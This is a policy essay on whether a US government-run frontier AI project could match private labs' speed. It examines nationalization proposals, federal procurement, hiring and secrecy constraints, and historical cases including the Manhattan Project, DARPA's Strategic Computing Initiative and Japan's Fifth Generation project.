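# Could a government run frontier AI development as fast as private labs? Limits of state capacity

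## What a government-run AI project would be, and the rules it would work under

In a government-run AI project, the state sets the goals, pays the costs and directs the work of building AI systems, using its own employees or contractors. Private companies, above all the American firms OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, currently build the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI. Since 2024, several people in and around American politics have proposed that the US government take over some or all of this work, and others expect that to happen regardless of any proposal.

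The question here is whether a government-run project would reach a given level of AI sooner or later than private labs. Most of the debate is about the broader question of whether the government should run such a project. Speed depends partly on money and legal authority, and partly on state capacity, which is a government's ability to carry out what it has decided to do. An agency with legal authority and a budget can still spend years buying its computers.

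### The proposals

The most official proposal is in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The Commission is a bipartisan body that advises Congress, and the first of its key recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, or AGI. (Its definition of AGI begins with systems that match people in every cognitive domain and ends, in the same sentence, with systems that surpass the sharpest minds at every task. Those are different finish lines, possibly years apart.)

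The proposal is more modest than its name suggests. The Commission asked for multiyear contracting authority to let the executive branch make long-term commitments to AI, cloud and data center companies. It also asked for a "DX rating", the top federal priority rating for defense orders, which requires suppliers to fill the rated orders before any others. Companies would therefore do the work and the government would pay them, much as in the Manhattan Project. The recommendation doesn't specify how much the government would spend or which agency would run the program.

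Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, predicted in *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 *Situational Awareness*, that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred core researchers moved to a secure site. He pictured something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture of labs, cloud companies and the government, rather than researchers employed by the military. His reasons were protection from spies, a proper chain of command and safety. He expected the government to start late and clumsily, and was not confident that it would be competent. He was counting on an emergency to make it act, as in the spring of 2020, when Congress voted more than a tenth of GDP in pandemic spending within weeks. But voting money is the step at which the US government can move fastest, and it would still have to buy, hire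 and build afterwards.

In early 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had long thought it might be better for AGI to be a government project, though he did not think this very likely on the current course (Slashdot, *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*). OpenAI was renegotiating its terms with the Pentagon at the time. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) attributes the remark to a belief that elected governments should outrank unelected companies. This argument is about legitimacy, so it would hold even if the government were slower.

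In August 2026, the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government turn the two companies into public agencies if they fail financially. Research would run like a national laboratory and computing like a water or power utility. Employees would receive civil service pay, and those who disliked that could leave. Schneier and Sanders would also limit training runs according to public cost and benefit, and drop the pursuit of AGI. Such an agency would be slower than a private lab partly by design. In October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* called for nationalization without waiting for a market failure, comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold.

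A separate dispute concerns who should own shares in AI companies. In June 2026, Ma reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to give the public half of the big AI companies, and that President Trump was speaking of a "partnership" that would pass some of their gains to Americans. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that government ownership would speed up a fusion of state and corporate power already under way. The government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but Stan (2026) noted in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism existed for public stakes in AI firms. In July, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) carried a report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake.

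Government ownership of shares alone would not make any of these companies a government-run project. A five percent shareholder collects dividends but does not choose which model to train next. Sanders's bill is harder to classify because he also wants the government to be able to block company decisions that could harm Americans.

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer rejects both outright government ownership of AI firms, which he calls "hard" nationalization, and equity stakes or profit-sharing, which he calls "soft". He argues that competition shows which designs work, because many firms try different ones and some fail. Once officials co-own the firms, they have to decide which companies and technical approaches deserve support, and fewer approaches get tried. This is an argument about speed, at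 least over the long run. It applies most strongly to a single state project that replaces the private labs, and much less to a small stake without voting rights. Schneier and Sanders also describe the best models as near-commodities that behave much alike. If they are right, rivalry among the labs may be producing less variety than Thierer supposes, though it could still be making them hurry.

Other critics would oppose a state project however fast it was. The physicist Max Tegmark called the Commission's plan a "suicide race" because nobody knows how to control a system that outdoes people at AI research. He would have the government build more limited AI tools instead (*Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, 2024). Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the danger of losing control as equally high under a US national project and under lightly regulated companies.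 Critics of the nuclear comparison include Gibbons (2026), who argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that it is misdirecting AI policy.

### What centralizing would do to speed

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines whether merging the labs would speed up development. A merged project could use all the chips that rival labs now divide among themselves, but it would probably be more bureaucratic, and having fewer separate teams might mean fewer new ideas. China might try to slow the project down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips. China might also centralize its own work in response, in which case the American lead might not grow even if American progress sped up. Forethought concludes that the net effect is unclear and calls its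 note rough.

That conclusion seems right given those premises, but it compares one project with several, which is not quite the same as comparing public with private. The gain from pooled chips comes only if the companies merge or give up their machines. A state laboratory that opened alongside the private ones would take on the bureaucracy without pooling any chips. Two private labs that merged would lose some variety even with no government involved. Bureaucracy is the factor that matters for whether the state's own rules would slow it down, and Forethought gives it one line. The record of earlier state programs is the best place to look for how large that effect is.

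### Four ways to organize the work

Forethought also points out that a government can be deeply involved in AI through defense contracts and partnerships, without running a single national project. The expected delay depends heavily on the arrangement.

In a civil-service agency, the researchers are federal employees. The National Security Agency and most of NASA's centers work this way. Such an agency hires under federal personnel rules, pays on federal scales and buys equipment under federal purchasing rules, so nearly every limit on government action applies to it directly.

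The government owns and funds a contractor-operated laboratory, but a university or company runs it and employs the staff. Sixteen of the Energy Department's seventeen national laboratories, including Los Alamos, are run this way. The main attraction is freedom from civil-service rules on hiring and pay, though the money still comes from Congress. Schneier and Sanders blur the two forms when they ask for something like the national labs but with civil-service pay, which the contractor arrangement is mostly meant to avoid.

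A private firm under state direction keeps its owners and staff while the government sets the goal. Aschenbrenner's Boeing comparison fits this arrangement. The government can direct a firm by contract or by compulsion. Slashdot reports that in early 2026 the Defense Department threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, which can force companies to accept government contracts. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) writes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the law might also let a president divert computing supplies from everyone else, though its reach is contested.

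The state can also be a customer, buying access to models that companies have built for their own reasons. When asked whether OpenAI's contracts would oblige it to hand an AGI to the Defense Department, Katherine Mulligan, who manages the company's national security partnerships, said no and added, "We control which models we deploy." Strictly speaking, this is not a government-run project, but it is the baseline for the others because companies develop frontier AI as fast as they can, and slow procurement delays only the government's use of it.

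Real plans mix these forms. The Commission's program falls between direction and purchase. In The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*, Altman suggested that governments might build and own the computing infrastructure, which could still leave the training to companies.

### A frontier lab's week, and where delay would enter

A frontier lab can make a researcher an offer within days and pay largely in stock. A federal agency has to advertise the job, rank the applicants and stay under a pay ceiling. If the work is secret, the new employee also needs a security clearance, which is official permission to see classified information. The required background investigation covers such things as finances and foreign contacts, and can take months. Clearances generally go only to US citizens, which rules out a large share of AI researchers.

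The lab is also always looking for more computing power. Its executives rent machines from cloud companies or order chips, and they can commit billions of dollars on their own authority and their board's. They still face physical limits. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Altman named energy as the binding constraint on building chips. A government project would face the same shortages and would also have to follow some rules of its own.

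Congress must fund the project through an appropriation, a law that allows an agency to spend money, usually for one year. When Congress is late, it often passes a continuing resolution, which holds agencies near last year's spending and usually bars new programs. The agency then buys under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchases. Its many requirements include open competition in most cases and a documented reason for the choice of supplier. A losing bidder can file a bid protest, a formal challenge that can halt the contract. Agencies can avoid most of the FAR by using an "other transaction", an agreement mainly for research and prototypes.

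If the project builds its own data center, it may need an environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, or NEPA, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. A private data center on private land often needs no federal review, though it still needs state and local permits. Using federal land or money can make a federal review necessary.

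Most of the daily work is small experiments. A researcher has an idea for a better training method or a cleaner set of data, trains a small model to test it, compares the result with the previous best and usually throws the idea away. A good lab does this many times a week across many teams, and uses the pattern of results to predict what will work at a larger scale. The researchers depend on a steady flow of outside software, papers and data. An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet or to less secure networks, so each of these has to come in by a controlled transfer, often after an inspection. Secret projects may also compartmentalize, giving each worker only the secret information their task requires. A researcher in one compartment may then repeat an experiment that has already failed in another.

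A lab periodically uses its best ideas in a large training run. The first and usually largest stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and it can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Further training and safety tests follow. Hastings-Woodhouse reported in 2025 that OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests at every doubling of "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. But company executives decide what to do about the results. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a government project have a board of technical experts with legal power to block the training of a new model. This would slow development deliberately, so the delay shouldn't count as a failure of state capacity.

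Timing matters more in frontier AI than in most fields governments have entered. According to Schneier and Sanders, a frontier model loses its value within months, and free models trail the leaders by only a few months. A state project that finished six months late could produce a model no better than those anyone could download.

A short, routine delay that keeps recurring can set a project back as much as a long, widely reported one that happens once. Suppose a team runs its experiments one after another and each takes three days. If the air gap adds a day to each, a year's work takes sixteen months. A permit that holds up a building for four months delays the team by the same amount, or by less if the team can rent machines elsewhere while it waits.

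| Limit | Civil-service agency | Contractor-operated laboratory | Private firm under state direction | State as customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriations | The whole budget | Nearly the whole budget | The government's share of the money | Only the government's purchases |
| FAR and bid protests | Every major purchase | The contract to run the lab; its own buying is somewhat freer | The government's contract with the firm | The government's contract with the firm |
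| Civil-service hiring and pay | Yes | No | No | No |
| Clearances and air gaps | If the work is secret | If the work is secret | If the work is secret | Only for secret uses of the model |
| Environmental review | Usually, for new sites | Usually, for new sites | On federal land or with federal money | Rarely |

### Why most of the evidence is American

The leading private labs are American, so people who want a state project mostly want an American one. The United States also keeps unusually open records of its failures. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reports on programs that run late or over budget, and inspectors general do the same inside the agencies. Bid protests also produce published decisions. China's government directs far more of its economy but publishes much less about its failures.

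These records are skewed toward failure. Programs in trouble attract auditors and leave more documentation than programs that work, and a classified success may leave no public trace. Anyone who counts cases will probably think the US government is somewhat less able than it is.

The rules also vary by country. The FAR and NEPA are American law, and a parliamentary government whose majority controls the budget seldom has to run on stopgap funding. A purchase that took an American agency two years might take another government two months, or five years. A few foreign cases, including some from Japan and Britain, help to separate the delays that come with any government from those that come with American law. Schneier and Sanders list Switzerland, Spain and Singapore as countries that already operate public AI labs.

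## The Manhattan Project: emergency powers, contractors and secrecy

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is the best-known case of a government building something new at great speed. The U.S.-China Commission named its AI proposal after it. The project was fast, but only after a slow start. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about a possible uranium bomb in August 1939. Roosevelt set up a small committee that October but did not approve full-scale production plants until the end of 1942, according to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), an Energy Department history.

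The Army took over the bomb project in the summer of 1942. The project's first commander, Colonel James Marshall, put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted at once. On September 17 the Army gave the job to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen construction of the Pentagon, and within two days he had moved to acquire the site. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, told Roosevelt that bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945. The first test explosion came in July 1945, 34 months after Groves's appointment.

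Workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs. Workers at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium, the alternative fuel, and scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapon. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in mid-1944. It cost $2.2 billion, or about $22 billion in 2008 prices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). In the peak year it took 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of GDP. Most of the project was factory construction. About 80% of the money went to Hanford and Oak Ridge and 4% to Los Alamos, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*.

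### Money and materials

At first the project avoided the yearly vote in Congress. Bush advised Roosevelt that defending the bomb before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous" to its secrecy. The first money therefore came from discretionary funds under the president's control, as Wellerstein describes, and later money from the War Department's budget for Army engineering. Because almost no members of Congress knew about the project, they could hardly cut its funding.

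This stopped working when the sums became too large to hide. In early 1944 the project's leaders expected to need at least $600 million for the next fiscal year. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes how they sought it from Congress. On February 18, Bush, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, briefed three House leaders, who promised to get the money through committee without revealing its purpose. Four senators made a similar promise in June. A year later Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman who had heard rumors of waste, wanted details before he would approve more money. Stimson and another congressman persuaded him not to object on the House floor by promising him a visit to some of the sites.

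Secrecy also protected the project's budget. Bush had guessed that the work would cost $400 million, a fifth of the final bill, and the Congressional Research Service cites an even lower early estimate of $148 million for 1942 to 1944. A peacetime program that far over budget would have faced hearings and probably a serious attempt to cancel it.

The project also had to compete for materials. The War Production Board, which controlled American industry during the war, gave each program a priority rating that factories had to follow in filling orders. According to the project's own procurement history (Manhattan District, 1947), officials kept its overall rating level with other war construction to avoid attracting attention, and raised it to AA-1 only in July 1944. A more useful power was the right to assign an AAA rating, the emergency rating that outranked the others, to any individual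 order that justified it. The project gained this right on September 26, 1942, nine days after Groves took command. From June 1943 it could also rate its purchases of machine tools without waiting for the Board to investigate. The project's own staff could now make decisions that might otherwise have taken weeks of argument between agencies. When copper ran short, the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the magnets at Oak Ridge.

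The DX rating that the Commission wants for AI would work similarly. But a priority rating doesn't produce more chips, and the buyers who had to wait would include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A state project could overtake them this way without the country reaching any given level of AI sooner.

### Building before the research was finished

In 1942 nobody knew how to make enough fuel for a bomb. Scientists had three methods for separating uranium-235 from ordinary uranium: pushing a gas through a porous barrier (gaseous diffusion), bending a beam of particles with giant magnets (electromagnetic separation) and spinning the material in a centrifuge. They could also try to make plutonium in a nuclear reactor. A committee of scientists could not tell which method was best, and in May it recommended pursuing all four at once. In November the project's leaders dropped the centrifuge, whose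 parts kept failing, and moved the other three directly to full-scale plants, skipping the pilot plants that a manufacturer would ordinarily build first.

On December 1, 1942, Groves told DuPont, the chemical company, to start on the plutonium plant, one day before Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction. Builders broke ground on the electromagnetic plant a month before its design was final, and began the gaseous diffusion building before anyone could make a usable barrier.

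Gosling reports that rust and sediment in the cooling oil shorted the coils of the first electromagnetic unit, and Groves shut it down in December 1943. The first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late. A pilot plant might have caught the fault, though building one would also have taken months. Trying several methods had an unplanned benefit, because the money spent on a disappointing method was not all lost. None of the uranium methods was doing well enough alone, so Groves arranged for slightly enriched uranium from one plant to be enriched further in another.

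Groves approached major contractors and persuaded them to take part. He appealed to DuPont's patriotism and told the company that the president gave the bomb high priority. DuPont's managers replied that mass production of plutonium by 1945 was possible but unlikely, but the company took the job. Groves also persuaded Tennessee Eastman to run the electromagnetic plant, which Stone & Webster built with equipment from Westinghouse, Allis-Chalmers and General Electric. The University of California ran Los Alamos.

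The Chicago physicists were disappointed to hand their reactor over to a company, but firms like DuPont already employed the engineers, buyers and construction managers whom the Army would otherwise have had to find. The Manhattan Project is good evidence for what a state can do by directing private industry in wartime. No civil-service agency built the plants, so the project is poor evidence about what such an agency could do.

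### What compartmentalization cost

The Army extended compartmentalization from the laboratories to almost every part of the project. Officials cut up plant blueprints so that nobody could see the whole design and split orders for raw materials among several suppliers. They gave workers at the electromagnetic plant a plausible but false account of what it made.

Written agreements set out how the rules applied between laboratories. In June 1943 Groves met Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos, and Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory. They listed what information the two laboratories could exchange and named the people who could share it. The list excluded production reactors and work schedules. For the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a named group leader had to go to Chicago in person. Anything the agreement had not foreseen needed special permission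 from the district engineer or Groves himself. Research often raises unforeseen questions, and these took the longest to answer under this system.

Participants disagreed about whether compartmentalization slowed the project. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that it had kept people from realizing they could make enough uranium-235 for bombs. Without compartmentalization, he said, they could have had the uranium eighteen months earlier. Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, complaining of doing a very hard job with "three hands tied behind your back". The physicist James Franck conceded that the Army had to be strict but spoke of a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time. Groves thought the policy had made people more efficient by keeping them to their own tasks.

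Szilard's figure is one critic's estimate, and it looks too high for the period after Groves took over. Most of the delays that Gosling documents from that period were engineering problems, such as dirty oil, unusable barriers and a shortage of electronic tubes. Freer conversation among physicists would not have fixed a problem like the dirty oil. It might have helped with thermal diffusion, another method of enriching uranium, which Philip Abelson was developing for the Navy. Roosevelt had excluded the Navy from the bomb project, and Groves was not up to date on its work until Oppenheimer wrote to him in April 1944. Groves then gave a contractor ninety days to bring a plant with 2,142 columns into operation, compared with 100 columns in Abelson's. Secrecy was only part of the cause of this delay, because Bush had received reports on Abelson's research in 1942 and concluded that the method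 would take too long.

Oppenheimer insisted on, and obtained, an exception to the rules at Los Alamos so that senior scientists could discuss one another's work at weekly colloquia. He thought they could not solve the hardest problems otherwise. The Nuclear Museum describes this openness as contained "inside the fence". The scientists could talk freely to each other partly because the Army censored their mail and kept them on an isolated site. An AI project could copy this by letting its researchers share their work with each other but not with outsiders. That would be easiest if the team fitted on one site, but a single spy could learn a great deal.

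### Hurried clearances and Soviet spies

Groves put the schedule ahead of clearances. When he chose Oppenheimer in February 1943, Oppenheimer had only an interim clearance, and his wife and brother were former Communists. In June an Army counterintelligence officer reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the party. In July Groves ordered that Oppenheimer receive clearance "without delay", regardless of the information about him, because he was "absolutely essential to the project". Groves later admitted that no agency responsible only for security would have cleared him.

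The project took the same attitude to foreigners. *Manhattan*, the Army's official history (Jones, 1985), describes American and foreign-born scientists coming together at Los Alamos, where a British team also worked. The modern practice of giving security clearances mainly to citizens would have kept some of these people out.

Soviet agents penetrated the project despite its secrecy. Counterintelligence officers found leaks at the Berkeley laboratory in early 1943, and the FBI found another at Chicago in April 1944. The most useful information came from Los Alamos, through David Greenglass, an Army sergeant, and Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee on the British team. The project's agents did not learn of the Los Alamos spying until after the war. When officials wrote an internal history in 1944, they still believed they had prevented any substantial loss, as Aftergood notes in *"Ingenuity" Could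 Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (2014). Officers had investigated more than 1,500 leaks, according to FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014), but most of the leaks they traced came from carelessness or ignorance.

The colloquia may well have helped Fuchs, but secrets also leaked from Berkeley and Chicago, which had no such exception to compartmentalization. Compartmentalization also does little to stop a spy whose job requires access to important secrets. This matters for AI because protection from spies is one of Aschenbrenner's main reasons for wanting a government project. Such a project would have to either investigate everyone properly and start more slowly, or waive clearances as readily as Groves did and lose some of that protection.

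### Secrecy and later invention

Another wartime program left better data on how much secrecy slows research, a question that participants' testimony can't settle. From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep their inventions secret. Gross (2022) studied the results in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*. The office issued more than 11,000 such orders, on inventions as varied as radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. An inventor under an order could not receive the patent, disclose the invention without permission, or appeal. The government lifted nearly all the orders on November 30, 1945. Gross left out the Manhattan Project's own patents, most of which remained secret after that date.

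The shared end date makes the study possible because an application from 1940 could stay secret for years, and one from 1945 for only a few months. Officials had picked the more important inventions for secrecy, so a direct comparison with public patents would have been misleading. Gross therefore compared secret patents with others of the same year and technical class, then examined whether the gap changed with the length of secrecy.

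Longer secrecy reduced follow-on invention for inventors and companies without government research contracts. Relative to their contemporaries, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited by at least one later patent than those filed in 1940, which stayed secret longer. Gross also estimates that the 1945 group received about 1.65 times as many citations. Patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left public showed no such pattern. The 1940 group's shortfall was concentrated among inventions that came three or four years later, and then it faded. Long secrecy therefore seems to have prevented some follow-on work in those years without permanently suppressing the original ideas.

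Firms also moved away from the fields where they had received secrecy orders. Gross's estimates imply that a firm whose wartime patent applications in a field had all become secret was 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in the late 1940s than one with almost no secret applications. For firms without government research contracts, the figure was about 40 points. Some of them may have turned to trade secrets instead of giving up on invention. The orders did keep technology hidden. New technical words from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or in books until 1945, when their use jumped.

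Gross found that secrecy had no detectable effect on citations for the government's own research contractors. These contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers, which plausibly explains the difference. If so, secrecy mostly harms people without access, and a state AI project could keep up its own pace in secret for some time. It would suffer later if it depended on outside researchers who had lost access to its ideas. How much later is hard to guess, because patent citations over several decades are a crude measure for a field in which an experiment takes days, and because private AI labs already keep many of their best methods secret.

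### Would the same methods work for AI?

Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, describes a "Manhattan Project for AI" as a project started by the US government that pools private computing power and spends a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program at its peak. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) write that this share would be about $100 billion a year today.

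*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) makes the best case for comparing AI development to the Manhattan Project. It argues that money can speed up a project only once researchers have broken the problem into parts that many people can work on at the same time. The US government could have spent 40% of GDP on nuclear physics in 1932 and still not had a bomb by 1935. By 1942, engineers could work on the remaining problems, and a huge budget made a large difference. Levin and Maas call this stage a "runway". If AI has reached this stage, and progress now depends mainly on building more of what already works, then a government that is good at large construction projects could contribute a lot. The pattern of spending is also similar, since AI developers spend far more on chips and data centers than on researchers.

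In 2020 Levin and Maas thought that the field had probably not reached the runway, partly because no AI lab had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding, which they thought investors would surely have provided if success looked close. They also assumed that private funders could not afford an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Neither point holds now, because the largest American technology companies together spend several times $100 billion a year, mostly on data centers. This spending is evidence that AI has reached the runway, but also that private companies are already making the large-scale effort themselves.

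Groves had no private competitors. No company was building an atomic bomb in 1942, so little of what the Army achieved would have happened without it. A state AI project would have to beat firms that are already working as fast as they can, and would probably need to take their staff and machines to do it. Many of the physicists Groves needed feared a German bomb, and the project could write to the draft authorities about deferments for key staff. An AI researcher who dislikes the government's terms can join a rival lab, unless the government has closed the rivals.

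The Congressional Research Service examined whether energy research could follow the Manhattan Project's model, comparing the programs by how clear their goals were and who would use the results. The bomb had one goal and one customer, while energy research had several, sometimes conflicting, goals and had to produce things that private buyers would want. AI looks more like energy research in both respects. Everyone at the New Mexico test could see whether the bomb had worked, but the Commission's definition of AGI contains two different standards for when it has been achieved.

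Having a single customer also let Groves freeze designs early. The electromagnetic plant followed a design from March 1943, and its output was still as valuable in the summer of 1945. An AI model built to a 28-month-old design would be far behind the frontier when it was finished.

Chessen and Martell object that AI is a general-purpose technology that has already spread around the world, so no one can keep it as a secret weapon. They prefer the model of Apollo, which was public and civilian. Their argument is mostly about public trust and wide adoption, and it would hold even if a secret project reached AGI first. Wellerstein would reserve anything like the Manhattan Project for threats as grave as a Nazi bomb, and notes that Germany never seriously tried to build one.

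An AI project could use some of Groves's methods more easily than others. A president could give it priority for chips and power, and it could pay several contractors to try different approaches. The hidden budget would be the hardest to repeat. In 1944 the Manhattan Project's leaders could not hide $600 million from the leaders of Congress, and a program costing $100 billion a year would need votes from members who knew what the money was for.

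## Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation: earlier state programs to build machine intelligence

The United States has already run a large peacetime program to build machine intelligence, with money that Congress voted openly. From 1983 to 1993, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the Pentagon, spent just over $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative. Its managers wanted computers that could see, hear, speak and think like a person. Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, which ran from 1982 to 1992, had a similar aim. Neither program produced such a machine. That could be because governments organize this kind of work badly, or because nobody could have built one in the 1980s. The first explanation would be much more worrying for a state AI project today.

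### A pyramid and a timetable

Robert Kahn, who headed DARPA's computing office, drew the Strategic Computing program as a pyramid, with networks and research equipment at the base, followed by chips, computer architecture (how processors and memory fit together), AI software, and intelligent machines at the top. Kahn wanted to advance every layer at once, but he didn't want to promise particular products because research results can't be scheduled. His boss, DARPA's director Robert Cooper, thought that Congress and the armed services would pay only for things they could picture. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* credits Cooper's willingness to name applications with selling the program to Washington.

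*Strategic Computing* (2002), by the historians Roland and Shiman, is the fullest account of what followed. While Kahn was in the hospital in September 1983, Cooper had a new recruit, Lynn Conway, rewrite the plan around one application for each service. The Army would get a driverless reconnaissance vehicle, the Air Force an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and the Navy software for managing battles. The plan came out in October, with ten-year timelines and a price of about $600 million for the first phase.

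The vehicle was supposed to cross 50 kilometers of open country at up to 60 kilometers an hour, look at a target and report back. DARPA estimated that this would take an expert system (a program that applies if-then rules taken from human specialists) running at 7,000 rules a second, when existing ones ran at 50 to 100. The vision software would need at least 10 billion instructions a second on a computer small enough to fit in the vehicle, when ordinary machines ran at 30 to 40 million. The applications therefore depended on chips, computers and software that other teams were only starting to invent. The plan set dates for all of these but included no way to adjust the rest when one was late.

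### What the three projects delivered

Clint Kelly, who managed the vehicle project, asked vision researchers how much progress would be reasonable and added about 20 percent. DARPA advertised the main contract and the vision work in January 1984. That August it gave the main contract, worth $10.6 million, to the aerospace company Martin Marietta. Carnegie Mellon University waited a year for its vision contract, and MIT waited nineteen months.

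DARPA then added a demonstration for May 1985, six months before the first planned one. Martin had no time for experimental parts, so it bought most of the vehicle off the shelf. The vehicle covered a kilometer of paved road in just under 18 minutes, slower than walking pace. More demonstrations followed, and Martin's engineers increasingly wrote software to pass the next one. The vision system might find the edge of the road one day and miss it the next. Dirt on the tarmac interfered with it, as did low autumn sun reflecting off polished pebbles. By November 1987 the vehicle averaged 14 kilometers an hour on a road and could steer around plastic trash cans. The Army had never shown much interest, and one officer complained that the vehicle's size, slow speed and white color would make it an easy target. DARPA canceled it in April 1988.

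The Pilot's Associate had a keener customer in the Air Force, whose engineers planned it as five cooperating expert systems that would watch for threats, monitor the aircraft and suggest tactics. Lockheed and McDonnell Aircraft led rival teams and paid half the cost themselves, hoping for an advantage in the competition to build the next fighter. The teams produced some useful components, but the project ended without a working assistant.

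Strategic Computing's battle management project succeeded. DARPA and the Navy set up a test room at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor, fed it the same data that the operations staff received, and had naval officers try each prototype. By 1987 one of the expert systems did in ninety minutes what took the staff about fifteen hours. Another went to sea on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson*. Its developers at Carnegie Mellon had no security clearances and didn't want any, so the Navy removed the classified data each time it sent the software back to them, and they had to improve the system using made-up data. A later tool called DART planned the movement of troops and supplies in the 1991 Gulf War, and by some accounts justified everything the program had spent on AI.

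### Bad management or bad timing?

Plenty of evidence suggests that Strategic Computing was badly managed. Kahn, Cooper and Conway all left within months of one another in 1985, and Kahn had kept his scheme for connecting the layers mostly in his head. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the program. Saul Amarel, who took over Kahn's office, spent much of two years defending its budget. The next head, Jack Schwartz, said that pursuing AI with existing methods was like rowing to the moon, and he cut spending on AI and robotics from $47 million in 1987 to under $31 million in 1989.

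The administration asked for $142 million for the program for 1986, but Congress's deficit-reduction cuts and its $12 million set-aside for a computing center at Syracuse University left DARPA with $104 million to use. The part of the program that developed new computers lost more than a third of its money between January and August, and some application projects never got the machines they were expecting.

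The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 also changed how DARPA chose its researchers. Its managers had been used to phoning a good researcher and more or less agreeing on a project before the proposal arrived. Now they had to publish notices, wait, and avoid close contact with possible bidders. Paul Losleben, who ran chip research, had twice his old budget but felt that he was accomplishing less. Others coped better, including Stephen Squires, who ran the architecture program and worked out a looser kind of announcement that the rest of DARPA later adopted.

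Better management would have saved time and money, but it probably wouldn't have produced an intelligent machine. Results varied widely within this badly run program. Speech recognition and software for understanding ordinary English met or beat the goals of the 1983 plan. Expert systems and computer vision, which had looked the most promising, were the biggest disappointments, even though they had the same directors and were subject to the same contracting law. Nobody managed to build an expert system that could be moved easily from one field to another, and no single vision program could handle every road.

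Carnegie Mellon's own test van, Navlab, is a useful comparison because its researchers were under much less pressure to stage impressive demonstrations. One of its successors reached 62 miles an hour on a highway using neural networks, a method that Strategic Computing had discounted. Yet when Roland and Shiman's book appeared in 2002, none of the Navlabs could do what the plan had promised for the Army's vehicle. Driverless vehicles first finished a long desert course in 2005, in a race for a DARPA prize, and even then the organizers gave them the route. *ARPA and SCI*, Gwern's review of the book, likewise suggests that many of the program's goals were premature.

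DARPA did get faster computers. Squires funded massively parallel machines, which divide a job among thousands of processors. The best known was the Connection Machine, made by the start-up Thinking Machines. These computers worked but were very hard to program for most jobs. The buyers were mostly the government and its contractors. John Alic noted in Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* (2003) that 90 percent of Thinking Machines' computers went to federal agencies or defense contractors. The company filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Alic still thinks it misleading to call Strategic Computing a failure, since its goals were so mixed and research can take decades to produce results. That is a fair defense of a research program, but it would do little to help a government trying to reach a particular level of AI before anyone else.

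### Japan's ten-year bet

The Fifth Generation had steadier management. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) and the country's computer companies set up a dedicated institute, ICOT, and gave it ten years: three for early research, four for building the parts and three for a complete prototype. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

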